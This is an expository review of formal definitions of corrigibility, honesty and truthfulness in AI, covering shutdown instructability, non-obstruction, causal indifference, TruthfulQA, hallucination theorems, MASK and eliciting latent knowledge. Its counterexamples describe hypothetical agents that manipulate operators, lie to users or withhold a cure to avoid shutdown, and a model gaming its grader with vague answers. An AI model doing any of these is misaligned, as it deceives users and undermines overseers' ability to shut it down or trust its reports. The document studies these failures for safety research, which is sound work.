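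Their proposed algorithm has something close to this. It maximizes a separate reward R among the policies that meet the three conditions, so it selects the always-off agent only if no other qualifying policy earns more. This could happen when the user is inattentive and never requests anything, because the only policies that ensure vigilance are then those that, given the user's information, never do worse than shutting down. If the agent is useful but risky, few policies besides staying off may qualify.

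### Shutdown alignment

Vigilance requires constant supervision, which is often impractical. Carey and Everitt therefore define a second property, "shutdown alignment", which leaves out the request:

if E[U | i] < E[U_off | i], then P(S = 0 | i) = 1

Some agents shut down whenever they should, whether or not anyone asks. Every shutdown instructable agent has this property, and a cautious agent that has it is also beneficial, by nearly the same proof. An agent that is always off has it vacuously.

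Another agent that meets this definition manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they say. Suppose the manipulation reliably reverses their requests, so that users who value the conversation ask the chatbot to stop and the others ask it to continue. The chatbot does the opposite and so gives all users what is good for them. Its average is 1/2, the same as for the chatbot that respects its users. But it deceives every user and disobeys every instruction, so its users clearly don't control it.

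Theorem 10 describes when shutdown alignment does require listening to people. A shutdown aligned agent must be at least weakly shutdown instructable (obedient on distribution, with the other two conditions unchanged) if it

- does not always shut down,
- can reliably shut down when it chooses to,
- remains uncertain about the user's values, in the sense that shutdown might be the better option whenever the user requests it or isn't vigilant, and
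- is cautious.

The theorem does not apply to the chatbot that inverts requests, because the chatbot can work out exactly what each user values and so fails the third condition. The first condition matters less than it seems. By the derivation above, a cautious agent that always shuts down is weakly shutdown instructable anyway, so the theorem's conclusion holds for it. The proof needs the condition because it starts from a case where the agent keeps running.

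Inverting requests is also fragile. Carey and Everitt show this with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to learn a person's hidden preferences from behaviour and maximize them. The person prefers one of three options, and the agent can manipulate the person before hearing which. Manipulation shifts some people's answers by one place, which the agent can reverse, but has no effect on other people's answers. An agent that expects the first kind of person and meets the second shifts an answer that was already right, and gets an average utility of −2/3. An agent that doesn't manipulate and does as it is told gets 2/3 with both.

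### Non-obstruction

In 2020, Turner proposed a test of what would happen if people had different goals, which he called "non-obstruction". An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if turning it on leaves people no less able to achieve any of them than leaving it off. A pocket calculator passes for practically every goal, while an AI that takes over the world to make paperclips passes only for the goal of making paperclips. Turner argued that non-obstruction is what people really want from corrigibility, and Michael Dennis suggested in a comment that corrigibility might be the only way to get it.

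Carey and Everitt turned this into a condition on their model. They replace the user's utility function with another and change the user's behaviour to go with it. For example, a user who disliked the chatbot now likes it and stops asking it to leave. The agent is non-obstructive if, after each such change in a given set,

E[U] ≥ E[U_off]

The chatbot that inverts requests fails this test. If the user comes to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot's score falls to −1, while shutting it down would give 0.

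Theorem 14 then largely confirms Dennis's guess. An agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that leaves a vigilant user vigilant. One direction follows from the proof about benefit. For the other, Carey and Everitt take an agent that might disobey and construct a user for whom disobedience is harmful enough to make the agent worse than having no agent. Suppose the agent ignores one request in a thousand and is otherwise worth 1, and shutting it down is worth 0. A user who loses more than 999 each time the agent ignores a request would be better off without it. Some loss is large enough to give the same result for any chance of disobedience, however small, so the agent must be certain to obey.

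Carey and Everitt use this to justify the strictness of their definition, and the justification is good if people's values might change in any way at all. But if there is a limit to how much anyone can lose from one ignored request, a small enough chance of disobedience would be tolerable, and the theorem doesn't establish how small that chance must be.

Carey and Everitt print the comparison with shutdown as a strict ">", although they call it "weakly" outperforming shutdown and their proofs treat it as "≥". With the strict sign, Theorem 14 would be false, because the always-off agent is obedient and ensures vigilance but only ever shuts down, so it can never do better than shutdown.

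Theorem 14 also leaves out caution, so the chatbot that controls the family's front door can be non-obstructive, since −5 is better than −10. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this gap, which comes from their choice of baseline. Turner compared the active AI with one that nobody turned on, and by that comparison the family is clearly worse off. Carey and Everitt instead compare it with one that is shut down after its first move. The stepwise baseline for impact measures had the same problem with delayed damage.

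### Causal indifference

Carey and Everitt also examined which existing designs would produce a shutdown instructable agent. Utility indifference, the compensating reward described earlier, does so only under strong assumptions, because its agent plans as if no request will come. A variant called causal indifference does better. Taylor described it in *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016), and in Carey and Everitt's notation the agent maximizes

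E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)]

where R_N rewards its normal task and R_S rewards shutting down. The agent plans for a world in which the request comes and for one in which it doesn't, and nothing it does can change the weight of either.

This repairs two earlier failures. The agent that saved 1 unit of utility by letting its shutdown circuit fail now scores 99 + 0 = 99 if it maintains the circuit and 100 − 1,000 = −900 if it doesn't, so it maintains it. The agent with the coin toss no longer has a reason to build its button-pressing arm. An intervention that keeps the button up has no effect on the coin, so the agent expects 5 with or without the arm.

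Taylor suggested implementing the interventions with a hidden die. A mechanism very rarely holds the button up, and equally rarely pushes it down. The agent gets utility only in these two cases, when pushing or guarding the button makes no difference. The rest of the time, the button works normally.

But the agent then plans as if a working button almost never existed. In the cases that matter to it, the button goes down just as often when nobody touches it as when somebody pushes it. It would therefore take any bet at better than even odds that an attempt to press the button will fail, and it would nearly always lose. Worse, if the button jams when people try to press it, they may try to stop the agent with bombs, which would interfere with its task. The agent has a reason to prevent this, for example by manipulating them psychologically beforehand. One could tell people not to use bombs,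 but Taylor considered this brittle and unrealistic.

Carey and Everitt add a simpler counterexample, in which manipulating the operator slightly increases the agent's reward for its normal task. The agent gains nothing by changing the request, but it manipulates the operator anyway, and the operator then sometimes fails to request shutdown when it is needed. The agent obeys every request it gets but is still worth −1/4 on average, which is worse than shutting it down. Both kinds of indifference therefore produce shutdown instructable agents only if one assumes that the agent doesn't influence people as a side effect.

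### Manipulation that comes with benefits

The definition also permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt say an agent could influence people's moods, their preferences or their instructions about matters other than shutdown, as long as it also does enough good. Their example is an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

Whether a vigilant person must request shutdown depends on when the agent delivers the benefit. Suppose the cure is worth 100 and losing control over the computing power is worth −30. If shutting the agent down would stop both, continuing is worth 70 and shutting down is worth 0, so a vigilant person need not request shutdown. But if the agent has already delivered the cure, shutting down is worth 100 and continuing is worth 70, so a vigilant person must request it. An agent that wants control over the computing power therefore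 does better to withhold the cure until it has that control, which looks a lot like the threats that vigilance was supposed to exclude.

Carey and Everitt's formula seems to allow some deception and withholding of information to avoid shutdown, although they also state that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown in these ways. Suppose that a chatbot's advice has a value of 1 for 60% of its users and −1 for the other 40%, and that users can't tell which group they are in unless the chatbot tells them. If it tells them, the second group turns it off and the average value is 0.6. If it tells everyone that the advice is good for them, users learn nothing, and the expected value of continuing is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for each of them. Because that is above 0, users who never request shutdown are vigilant. The chatbot therefore meets all three conditions while lying to 40% of its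 users in order to stay on. Vigilance depends on the information people have, and the definition doesn't require the agent to give them more.

### Testing the definition

The definition has two advantages that are reasons to accept these gaps. It guarantees non-negative average utility, which earlier definitions did not, and it concerns behaviour, which Carey and Everitt consider easier to test than incentives or intentions. By contrast, Soares and colleagues wrote that an agent should not "attempt" to manipulate people, which would require defining intention.

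The guarantee holds but is modest, since a machine that does nothing also meets it. It is acceptable for certifying that an agent will do no harm on average, but it does not establish that people are in control, as the cancer example shows.

The argument about testing is convincing only for obedience. Testers can request shutdown and see whether the agent stops, but this can't establish certainty. An agent that ignores one request in a thousand has about a 37% chance of passing a thousand tests. To test vigilance, they would need to know how good the agent's future behaviour will be for people, and to test caution, they would need to know how good shutting it down would be. Carey and Everitt admit that both conditions refer to the human's true utility function. They add that anyone who had this function could build an agent to maximize it, and would have much less need for shutdown requests.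 Corrigibility was meant to protect people from mistakes in specifying that function, so Carey and Everitt don't consider an algorithm that requires the function a satisfactory solution.

Carey and Everitt suggest approximations instead. AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan to help people stay vigilant, and attainable utility preservation could encourage caution without a full account of human values. But under attainable utility preservation, an agent can again build a helper without penalty, and Carey and Everitt expect that existing methods will sometimes fail to guarantee vigilance. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* objects that their framework is less practical because it needs an explicit human utility function, though the paper's own proof that people benefit also assumes a vigilant human.

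## Honesty defined as making no false statements, 2021 to 2026

By Carey and Everitt's definition, a chatbot can be shutdown instructable while it lies to 40% of its users, because none of the three conditions mentions truth. Other researchers have defined truth-telling directly. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separated two properties that people often confuse:

- Truthful: for every statement S, if the system states S, then S is true.
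- Honest: for every statement S, if the system states S, then it believes S.

Suppose a chatbot believes the superstition that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. If it repeats this, it is honest but not truthful. If it tells a customer that breaking a mirror doesn't bring bad luck, in order to sell one, it is truthful but not honest.

Evans and colleagues recommend truthfulness as the standard for AI systems, mainly because people can check a statement against the world without settling what a system believes, or whether it believes anything. They also worry about a loophole in honesty. If training rewards both honesty and a false statement, a system can get both rewards by believing the falsehood, which they call "strategic delusion". Since nobody knows every truth, their practical standard is to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false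 and that an AI system of the time could have recognized as such.

A system that never states anything meets both definitions vacuously. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this, and they want developers to make systems less likely to state falsehoods and more likely to state truths when asked. But their standard does not include the second aim. It almost never requires a system to reveal anything, because they found informativeness too vague to enforce.

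A system can also answer every question without risking a false statement, for example by answering every question about the weather with "Either it will rain or it won't". The vacuity check that chip designers use would detect the silent system but not this one. The check replaces "S is true" with "false", which turns the definition into a harder requirement that the system state nothing, and it detects systems that meet this requirement. The system that produces tautologies escapes detection because it makes statements.

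### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" and true but irrelevant remarks both count. Lin and colleagues state that a model that always answers "No comment" is perfectly truthful. They therefore scored separately whether each answer was informative, meaning that it reduced the uncertainty raised by the question. The scores below are percentages, and the models are long obsolete.

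| | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No comment" to everything | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A person with internet access | 94 | 93 | 87 |
| GPT-3, largest size, with a prompt encouraging truthfulness | 58 | 63 | 21 |
| UnifiedQA, smallest size | 58 | 49 | 8 |
| GPT-Neo, smallest size | 44 | 54 | 10 |
| GPT-J, a larger relative of GPT-Neo | 27 | 90 | 18 |

The best-known finding at the time was that larger models were less truthful. GPT-J, for example, was less truthful than the smaller GPT-Neo. But the small models often gave uninformative answers. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror." The larger model does better in the last column, and about a fifth of the informative answers were true for both GPT-Neo and GPT-J. Much of the small models' apparent truthfulness therefore came from uninformative answers. This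 doesn't explain the whole effect, because GPT-J also did worse in a multiple-choice version where no model could decline to answer.

Informativeness alone is no better a measure. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), which used the same test, told its human raters that a false answer can be informative. A system that confidently made everything up could therefore be 100% informative, and only the joint score excludes both this system and the silent one. A trivial judge can also score well. Lin and colleagues trained a model to judge truthfulness, and it agreed with people on 96% of the answers from the largest GPT-3 with its default prompt, but a judge that called every answer false would have agreed on 80%.

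### What the hallucination theorems assume

Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a lower limit on how often certain models hallucinate. In their simplified setting, each document states at most one arbitrary fact, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. A document that states none contains the "empty fact", which by definition is never a hallucination. A model that only writes documents without facts therefore never hallucinates, so the theorem needs a condition that excludes it.

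The condition is a form of calibration. Among all the facts that the model states with a given probability, the average frequency in real text must equal that probability. Let M be the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training documents, and let C measure how far the model is from calibration. Then, with high probability,

hallucination rate ≥ M − C − small corrections

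M estimates how often the next document will state a fact that never appeared in training. If this happens 20% of the time, a calibrated model must give about 20% of its probability to claims that never appeared in training. The training data doesn't show which of these claims are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of the 20% goes to false claims.

The silent model avoids the limit because its C is large. Suppose that 60% of documents state a fact. The silent model gives the empty fact a probability of 1 when the correct probability is 0.4, so C is at least 0.6. The limit is then at most 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, which rules out nothing. Calibration thus serves as the competence requirement, although a model can be calibrated without knowledge, as the forecasters found. For example, a model that states every conceivable fact equally often is calibrated, even though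 nearly everything it states is false.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". They take a pile of responses, half of them valid ones from the training text and half random errors, and use the model to sort it. A response counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible wrong answers. If e is the share of the pile that the model sorts wrongly, then

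error rate ≥ 2e − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid answers to a question. δ, another measure of miscalibration, compares the total probability the model gives to the responses it sorts as valid with the total the training text gives them. The formula means that a calibrated model that cannot recognize valid answers will also fail to produce them.

Kalai and colleagues remark that a model which always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and their formula allows for this. Suppose the training text answers 70% of questions about birthdays and admits ignorance on the other 30%. This model classifies only "I don't know" as valid, so it wrongly rejects 70% of the valid half of the pile. The error rate e over the whole pile is therefore 0.35, and 2e is 0.7. But the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 1 where the training text gives it 0.3, so δ is also 0.7, which cancels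 2e and leaves no lower limit on errors.

If a fifth of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a calibrated model that does answer should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. With a billion training examples and 364 wrong dates for each person, the theorem's corrections lower this minimum only to about 19%.

Hallucination is still avoidable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic, replies "I don't know" to everything else, and never errs. The theorems apply to a model that has only learned to predict text. Later training can teach it to abstain, but makes it less calibrated. Without calibration as a premise, a model that says nothing would refute the claim that language models must hallucinate.

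### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute the many hallucinations that remain after later training to the way people grade models. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than "I don't know". They prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, regardless of the model's beliefs. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this grading. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) repeated the argument in *Nature*. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four other widely used benchmarks also give no reward for abstaining.

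Accuracy does exclude the silent system, which scores 0. But it does so by favouring a system that bluffs whenever it is unsure.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9. (For 75% they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that look up documents before answering, uses a penalty of 4. A system that is right with probability p then expects

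p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

from answering and 0 from abstaining. At 90% confidence, answering is worth 0.5 points. At 70% it is worth −0.5, and the two options are equal at 80%.

Suppose that a system is 95% confident on 60 questions and 30% confident on another 40, and that its confidence is accurate.

| | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy score | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 69 | 31 | 69 | −55 |
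| Answers only the 60 | 57 | 3 | 57 | 45 |
| Never answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty puts the careful system first, as intended, but the silent system now scores higher than the one that answers everything. The silent system's score of 0 also makes it look worse than the rule implies. Rescaling the rule to remove negative numbers gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.8 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Every comparison between systems stays the same, but the silent system scores 80%.

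*Why RAGs Hallucinate* does not tell the systems about the penalty, because it is meant to measure how products behave as sold. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in every question, since otherwise a system has to guess how cautious to be. Stating it also lets testers vary it. At a threshold of 0, wrong answers carry no penalty, so a system that still refuses to answer gives up points it could earn by guessing. A system that knows nothing and guesses only at very low thresholds would behave correctly at every threshold, but it would do so without claiming knowledge it lacks.

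### What the silent system scores on current tests

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked models 6,000 difficult questions and told them to answer only if confident. Their index is

100 · (correct − incorrect) / all questions

This is a penalty of 1, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%. They point out that a model that never answered would have ranked 4th among the 36 they tested, ahead of GPT-5, which shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it failed to get right. Jackson and colleagues reply that no real model came close to never answering, since even the one that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. That is a fair defence of the index as a way to compare existing models, but a weaker defence of using it as a training target.

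Models have since improved, so a silent system no longer ranks near the top, although the scoring rule is no better. In 2026 Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, listed GPT-6 Astra at 44. In October 2026 it removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell. A silent system would still have scored 0, so its rank can rise whenever the questions get harder.

Other recent evaluations report abstention in different ways. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred language models, gives the share of a model's failures that are abstentions rather than wrong answers. It also gives an F-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a stress test of 100 questions, all of which the model should decline.

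| Measure | Score of a system that never answers |
|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues, index | 0, on a scale from −100 to 100 |
| Jackson and colleagues, hallucination rate | 0%, the best possible |
| *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, score with penalty | 0, on a scale from −4 to 1 |
| *Jais 3*, abstention among failures | 100%, the best possible |
| *Jais 3*, F-score | 0, the worst possible |
| *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*, stress test | 100%, the best possible |

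Each measure on which a model would score best by never answering is reported alongside another that would reveal this behavior. The stress test, for instance, comes with a set of 50 items that includes answerable ones, on which two of the three models were sometimes too cautious. Readers may be misled if they look at only one of the measures. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's list, at 1%, while the next lowest was 12%. A model of that size cannot know much, so it presumably ranked first because it declined to answer nearly every question.

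Developers also use these rules as training rewards. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can greatly reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models. The reward has to stay moderate because, if a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention r, answering has the higher expected score only when the model's confidence is above r. As r approaches 1, the best policy approaches always abstaining.

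*KARL* (2026) found that training taught the model to give vague answers when another language model judged whether each answer was correct, incorrect or an abstention. The judge could accept a vague answer as correct if it contained the right fact and as an abstention if it didn't, so the model avoided the penalty for errors either way. The fix was to search for phrases such as "I don't know" first and let the judge decide only whether the remaining answers were correct. Vague answers no longer avoid the penalty, but a sincere hedge in unusual words now counts as an error if the answer is wrong.

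### MASK

These tests compare answers with facts, so they measure truthfulness. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure honesty. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt pressures the model to misstate the proposition. Other prompts ask about it neutrally, three times in the same way. For yes-or-no propositions, two more neutral prompts ask related questions. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts that belief. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of examples with a lie.

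In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 27% of cases and Grok 2 in 63%. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more, which supports measuring accuracy and honesty separately.

Evasive answers do not count as lies, and neither do answers from a model without a consistent belief. A system that evades every question therefore has an honesty score of 100%. A system that answers yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin scores about 97%, far above any model in the study. Its five neutral answers all agree only one time in 16, and its statement under pressure contradicts them in half of those cases, so it lies in 1 case out of 32.

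Ren and colleagues also report how often each model was explicitly honest, and none was in more than 46% of cases. On that measure the evasive system scores 0 and the coin-flipper about 3%. A system that answers neutral questions well and evades only when pressed to lie would also score 0, which is too harsh, because declining to write a false press statement may be exactly what an honest assistant should do. The separate accuracy score helps distinguish the two evasive systems, because beliefs can be measured in a system that evades only under pressure but not in one that evades everything.

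The design also partly addresses strategic delusion. If a system adopts a false belief only while under pressure, its neutral answers will differ from its answers under pressure, and the test will record a lie. A system that holds the false belief permanently passes as honest but gets a lower accuracy score.

### True answers that do not help

A competence clause works best when each question has one short answer that the graders know. Jackson and colleagues ask for names, dates and numbers, so a true but irrelevant statement gets no credit. The clause is then almost as exact as the cryptographers' requirement that the recipient recover the message, except that it doesn't settle how many answers are enough.

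A system can respond to an open question with a true statement on the right subject that doesn't answer it. Lin and colleagues asked what would happen if a penny dropped from the top of the Empire State Building struck you, and the smallest GPT-3 model answered that the penny would fall to the ground. The rater instructions in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* require only "potentially relevant" information and exclude remarks that are entirely off-topic. A system could do well under such instructions by making safe, true statements related to each question.

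Long answers are also hard to score. Kalai and colleagues suggest treating a biography as an error if it contains any falsehood. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being true, a biography with 20 claims is free of errors about 67% of the time, while one with a single claim is free of errors 98% of the time. The rule therefore favours a biography that makes one trivial claim. Kalai and colleagues add that counting the errors would be a natural alternative. But if the score is the share of claims that are true, a system can include one serious falsehood among 19 trivial truths and still score 95%.

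A system can also mislead by choosing which true statements to make. Suppose a buyer asks whether a used car is reliable, and the system knows that the engine is new, the brakes are sound and the gearbox is about to fail. If it mentions only the engine and the brakes, its answer is relevant and scores full marks for truth and informativeness together. MASK would not count the answer as a lie either, because Ren and colleagues deliberately excluded lies of omission.

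Evans and colleagues want systems to avoid misleading people with true statements, but their standard doesn't require this, nor does it require informativeness. Instead they suggest asking follow-up questions, such as whether a trusted third party would judge the earlier statement misleading. A truthful system that knows about the gearbox could not answer "no". It could decline to answer, as their standard allows, and the buyer would then have to take the refusal as a warning, which works only if the system normally answers such questions.

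## Honesty defined as reporting what the system knows, 2021 to 2026

A system that praises a used car's engine and leaves out its failing gearbox states nothing false, but it fails to report something it knows. MASK infers a system's beliefs from its answers, while other researchers look inside the system for latent knowledge, information it holds internally whether or not its output states it. On this approach, a system is honest if its answers report what it knows.

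### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that runs a high-security building to protect a diamond. Its main part is a predictor, a neural network that takes the camera's view and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan whose video looks best. The plans themselves are too complicated for people to follow. One plan might stop a burglar, while another might let the burglar take the diamond and hang a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted video would show a diamond in both cases.

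The predictor could hardly forecast the second video without representing the picture somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a reporter, another part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They count the problem as solved if the system never gives an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. The system must also predict about as well as before and take about as long to run.

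These conditions exclude the most obvious trivial systems. A system that knows nothing meets the honesty condition vacuously, but it predicts badly. A system that always replies "I don't know" fails whenever it knows that the diamond is gone, because "no" would be a better answer. The difficulty is that Christiano and colleagues do not formally define "knows". They rely on clear cases, such as a system that forecasts the video correctly because of the picture but denies that there is a picture.

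Nobody can train a network directly on a condition about what it knows. The obvious substitute is to train the reporter to match people's answers about videos in which people can tell what happened. At least two very different reporters would do this perfectly:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether that point is in the room.
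- The human simulator takes the predicted video and the planned actions, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

In the training videos, people correctly judge what happened, so the two reporters give the same answers. They differ only when a plan fools people. If a picture covers the camera, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". The simulator is a trivial system because it meets the training condition without reporting what the predictor knows.

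Human error makes the problem worse because training then favours the simulator. If people label 1,000 videos and get 5 wrong, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator matches only 995.

Better data helps only up to a point. Suppose one person operates the building, tries to fool the others, and then labels the videos with what really happened. These labels expose a simulator that copies an ordinary viewer, but not one that copies a viewer who thinks of every trick the operator could. The AI may later use tricks that no person understands.

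### Penalties that the simulator escapes

Because the two reporters can agree on all the training data, Christiano and colleagues next looked for penalties on the simulator's inner workings. For each penalty, they described a case in which training could still prefer a bad reporter.

| What the penalty discourages | Why it should favour the translator | How a bad reporter can still win |
|---|---|---|
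| Complexity | The simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | Translating from a very large predictor is more complex still |
| Computing time | The simulator has to reason through the whole scene to answer one question | The human reasoning in the training cases is easy, and the predictor is very large |
| Reading the predictor's late results | The predicted video comes last | What people will believe is settled before what will happen |
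| Working with many different predictors | The simulator needs only the video and the actions, which any predictor can supply | It checks for one particular predictor and gives nonsense answers with any other |
| Inconsistent answers across cases | The simulator reports tampering only where people could see it | It works out a set of answers that passes people's checks |

The first penalty, on size, fails when translating from the predictor takes more parameters than modeling human reasoning. Suppose a model of human reasoning takes 10 million parameters. If translating from a small predictor takes 1 million, the penalty selects the translator. But translating from a larger predictor that describes the world atom by atom might take 50 million, and then the penalty selects the simulator.

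The third penalty fails in a less obvious way. Suppose a burglar first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is rigged, the question of whether people will believe the diamond is safe is settled, but the question of whether the burglar will take it is not. A reporter that answers as soon as either question is settled can stop earlier than the translator, and its answer is wrong if the burglar then steals the diamond.

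The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, then held a contest for new proposals. It received 197 and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because the simulator gives the same answer whenever two videos look the same. But a simulator can also vary its answers, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video. Others suggested penalizing a reporter if another program could use its workings to predict human behaviour, but a simulator with deliberately scrambled workings avoids the penalty.

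All these bad reporters are hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal as soon as they find a plausible case in which it fails. They say it is not obvious which reporter ordinary training would find. They also consider their argument against the consistency penalty far from conclusive, because keeping false answers consistent across many cases could take more computation than translating. The objections are good reasons not to rely on any of these penalties, but they are not evidence that trained networks contain human simulators.

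### Contrast-consistent search

The human simulator fits because people supply the labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels. They argued that truth follows logical rules that few other features inside a language model are likely to follow. For example, a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

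The method, contrast-consistent search, first turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair. "Are cats mammals?" becomes x⁺, the question with the answer "Yes", and x⁻, the same question with the answer "No". The language model processes both texts, and the researchers record its activations, the numbers it computes internally. They then train a probe, a small separate program that takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a number p between 0 and 1, which is supposed to be the probability that the text is true.

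One trivial probe detects only the last word. It gives 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No". These outputs are perfectly consistent, but they amount to answering "Yes" to everything. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activations of the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts.

Training then minimizes the average of this loss over all the pairs:

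[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gives 0.5 satisfies it, so Burns and colleagues added the second term, the confidence loss, which is zero only if one of the two probabilities is zero. The confidence loss would not work alone either, because a probe that always gives 0 satisfies it.

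| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with the correct answers. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with several wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so it recovered correct answers that the model no longer gave.

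The method still needs some human input. The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two answers means "yes", so Burns and colleagues chose the reading that gave the higher accuracy, though they also describe a way to choose without labels. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review, adds that someone has to assemble questions with clear positive and negative cases.

### Any yes-or-no feature will do

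Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss has nothing in particular to do with knowledge. Their Theorem 1 concerns any feature h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. It might be whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

Substituting these into the consistency loss gives

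[h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

The confidence loss is

min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}² = 0

because one of the two numbers is always 0. The total is therefore zero, the lowest possible value. The probe's final answer to a question is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is h(q). So the probe answers "yes" to exactly the questions with an even number of letters, and no probe has a lower loss.

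Burns and colleagues trained on about 600 questions from most of their datasets. There are 2⁶⁰⁰ ways to answer 600 questions with yes or no, and all of them give zero loss. The confidence loss requires only that the answers be definite, so a probe can satisfy it without any knowledge of the subject, just as a weather forecaster can be calibrated without knowing any meteorology.

Theorem 2 covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any yes-or-no feature, there is another probe with the same loss whose answers match the feature. The construction replaces p with 1 − p for both texts of every pair on which the original probe disagrees with the feature. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency loss is 0.01 either way. The theorem needs a small correction to the confidence loss, which originally rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1, so that it treats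 both alike.

These theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. A real probe can only take a weighted sum of activations, and perhaps no weighted sum reveals whether a question has an even number of letters. Which of the features it can express a probe learns depends on the prompt, the model and the training algorithm. Training could favour truth, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that no argument guarantees this, and that it could not be because truth is logically consistent, since every other feature is equally consistent.

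### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what training finds in practice in three language models: Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions. Besides contrast-consistent search, they tried two standard methods for finding the main pattern in unlabelled data, principal component analysis and k-means clustering. They ran each method with 50 random seeds.

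In the first experiment, the question was whether a film review was positive or negative. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, all three methods had done well without the extra words, but with them, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Principal component analysis and k-means sorted the prompts by their last word instead. The 50 contrast-consistent probes differed only in their random starting values, but many of them also sorted the prompts by last word, some with 100% accuracy. The extra words had less effect on the results for T5-FLAN-XXL.

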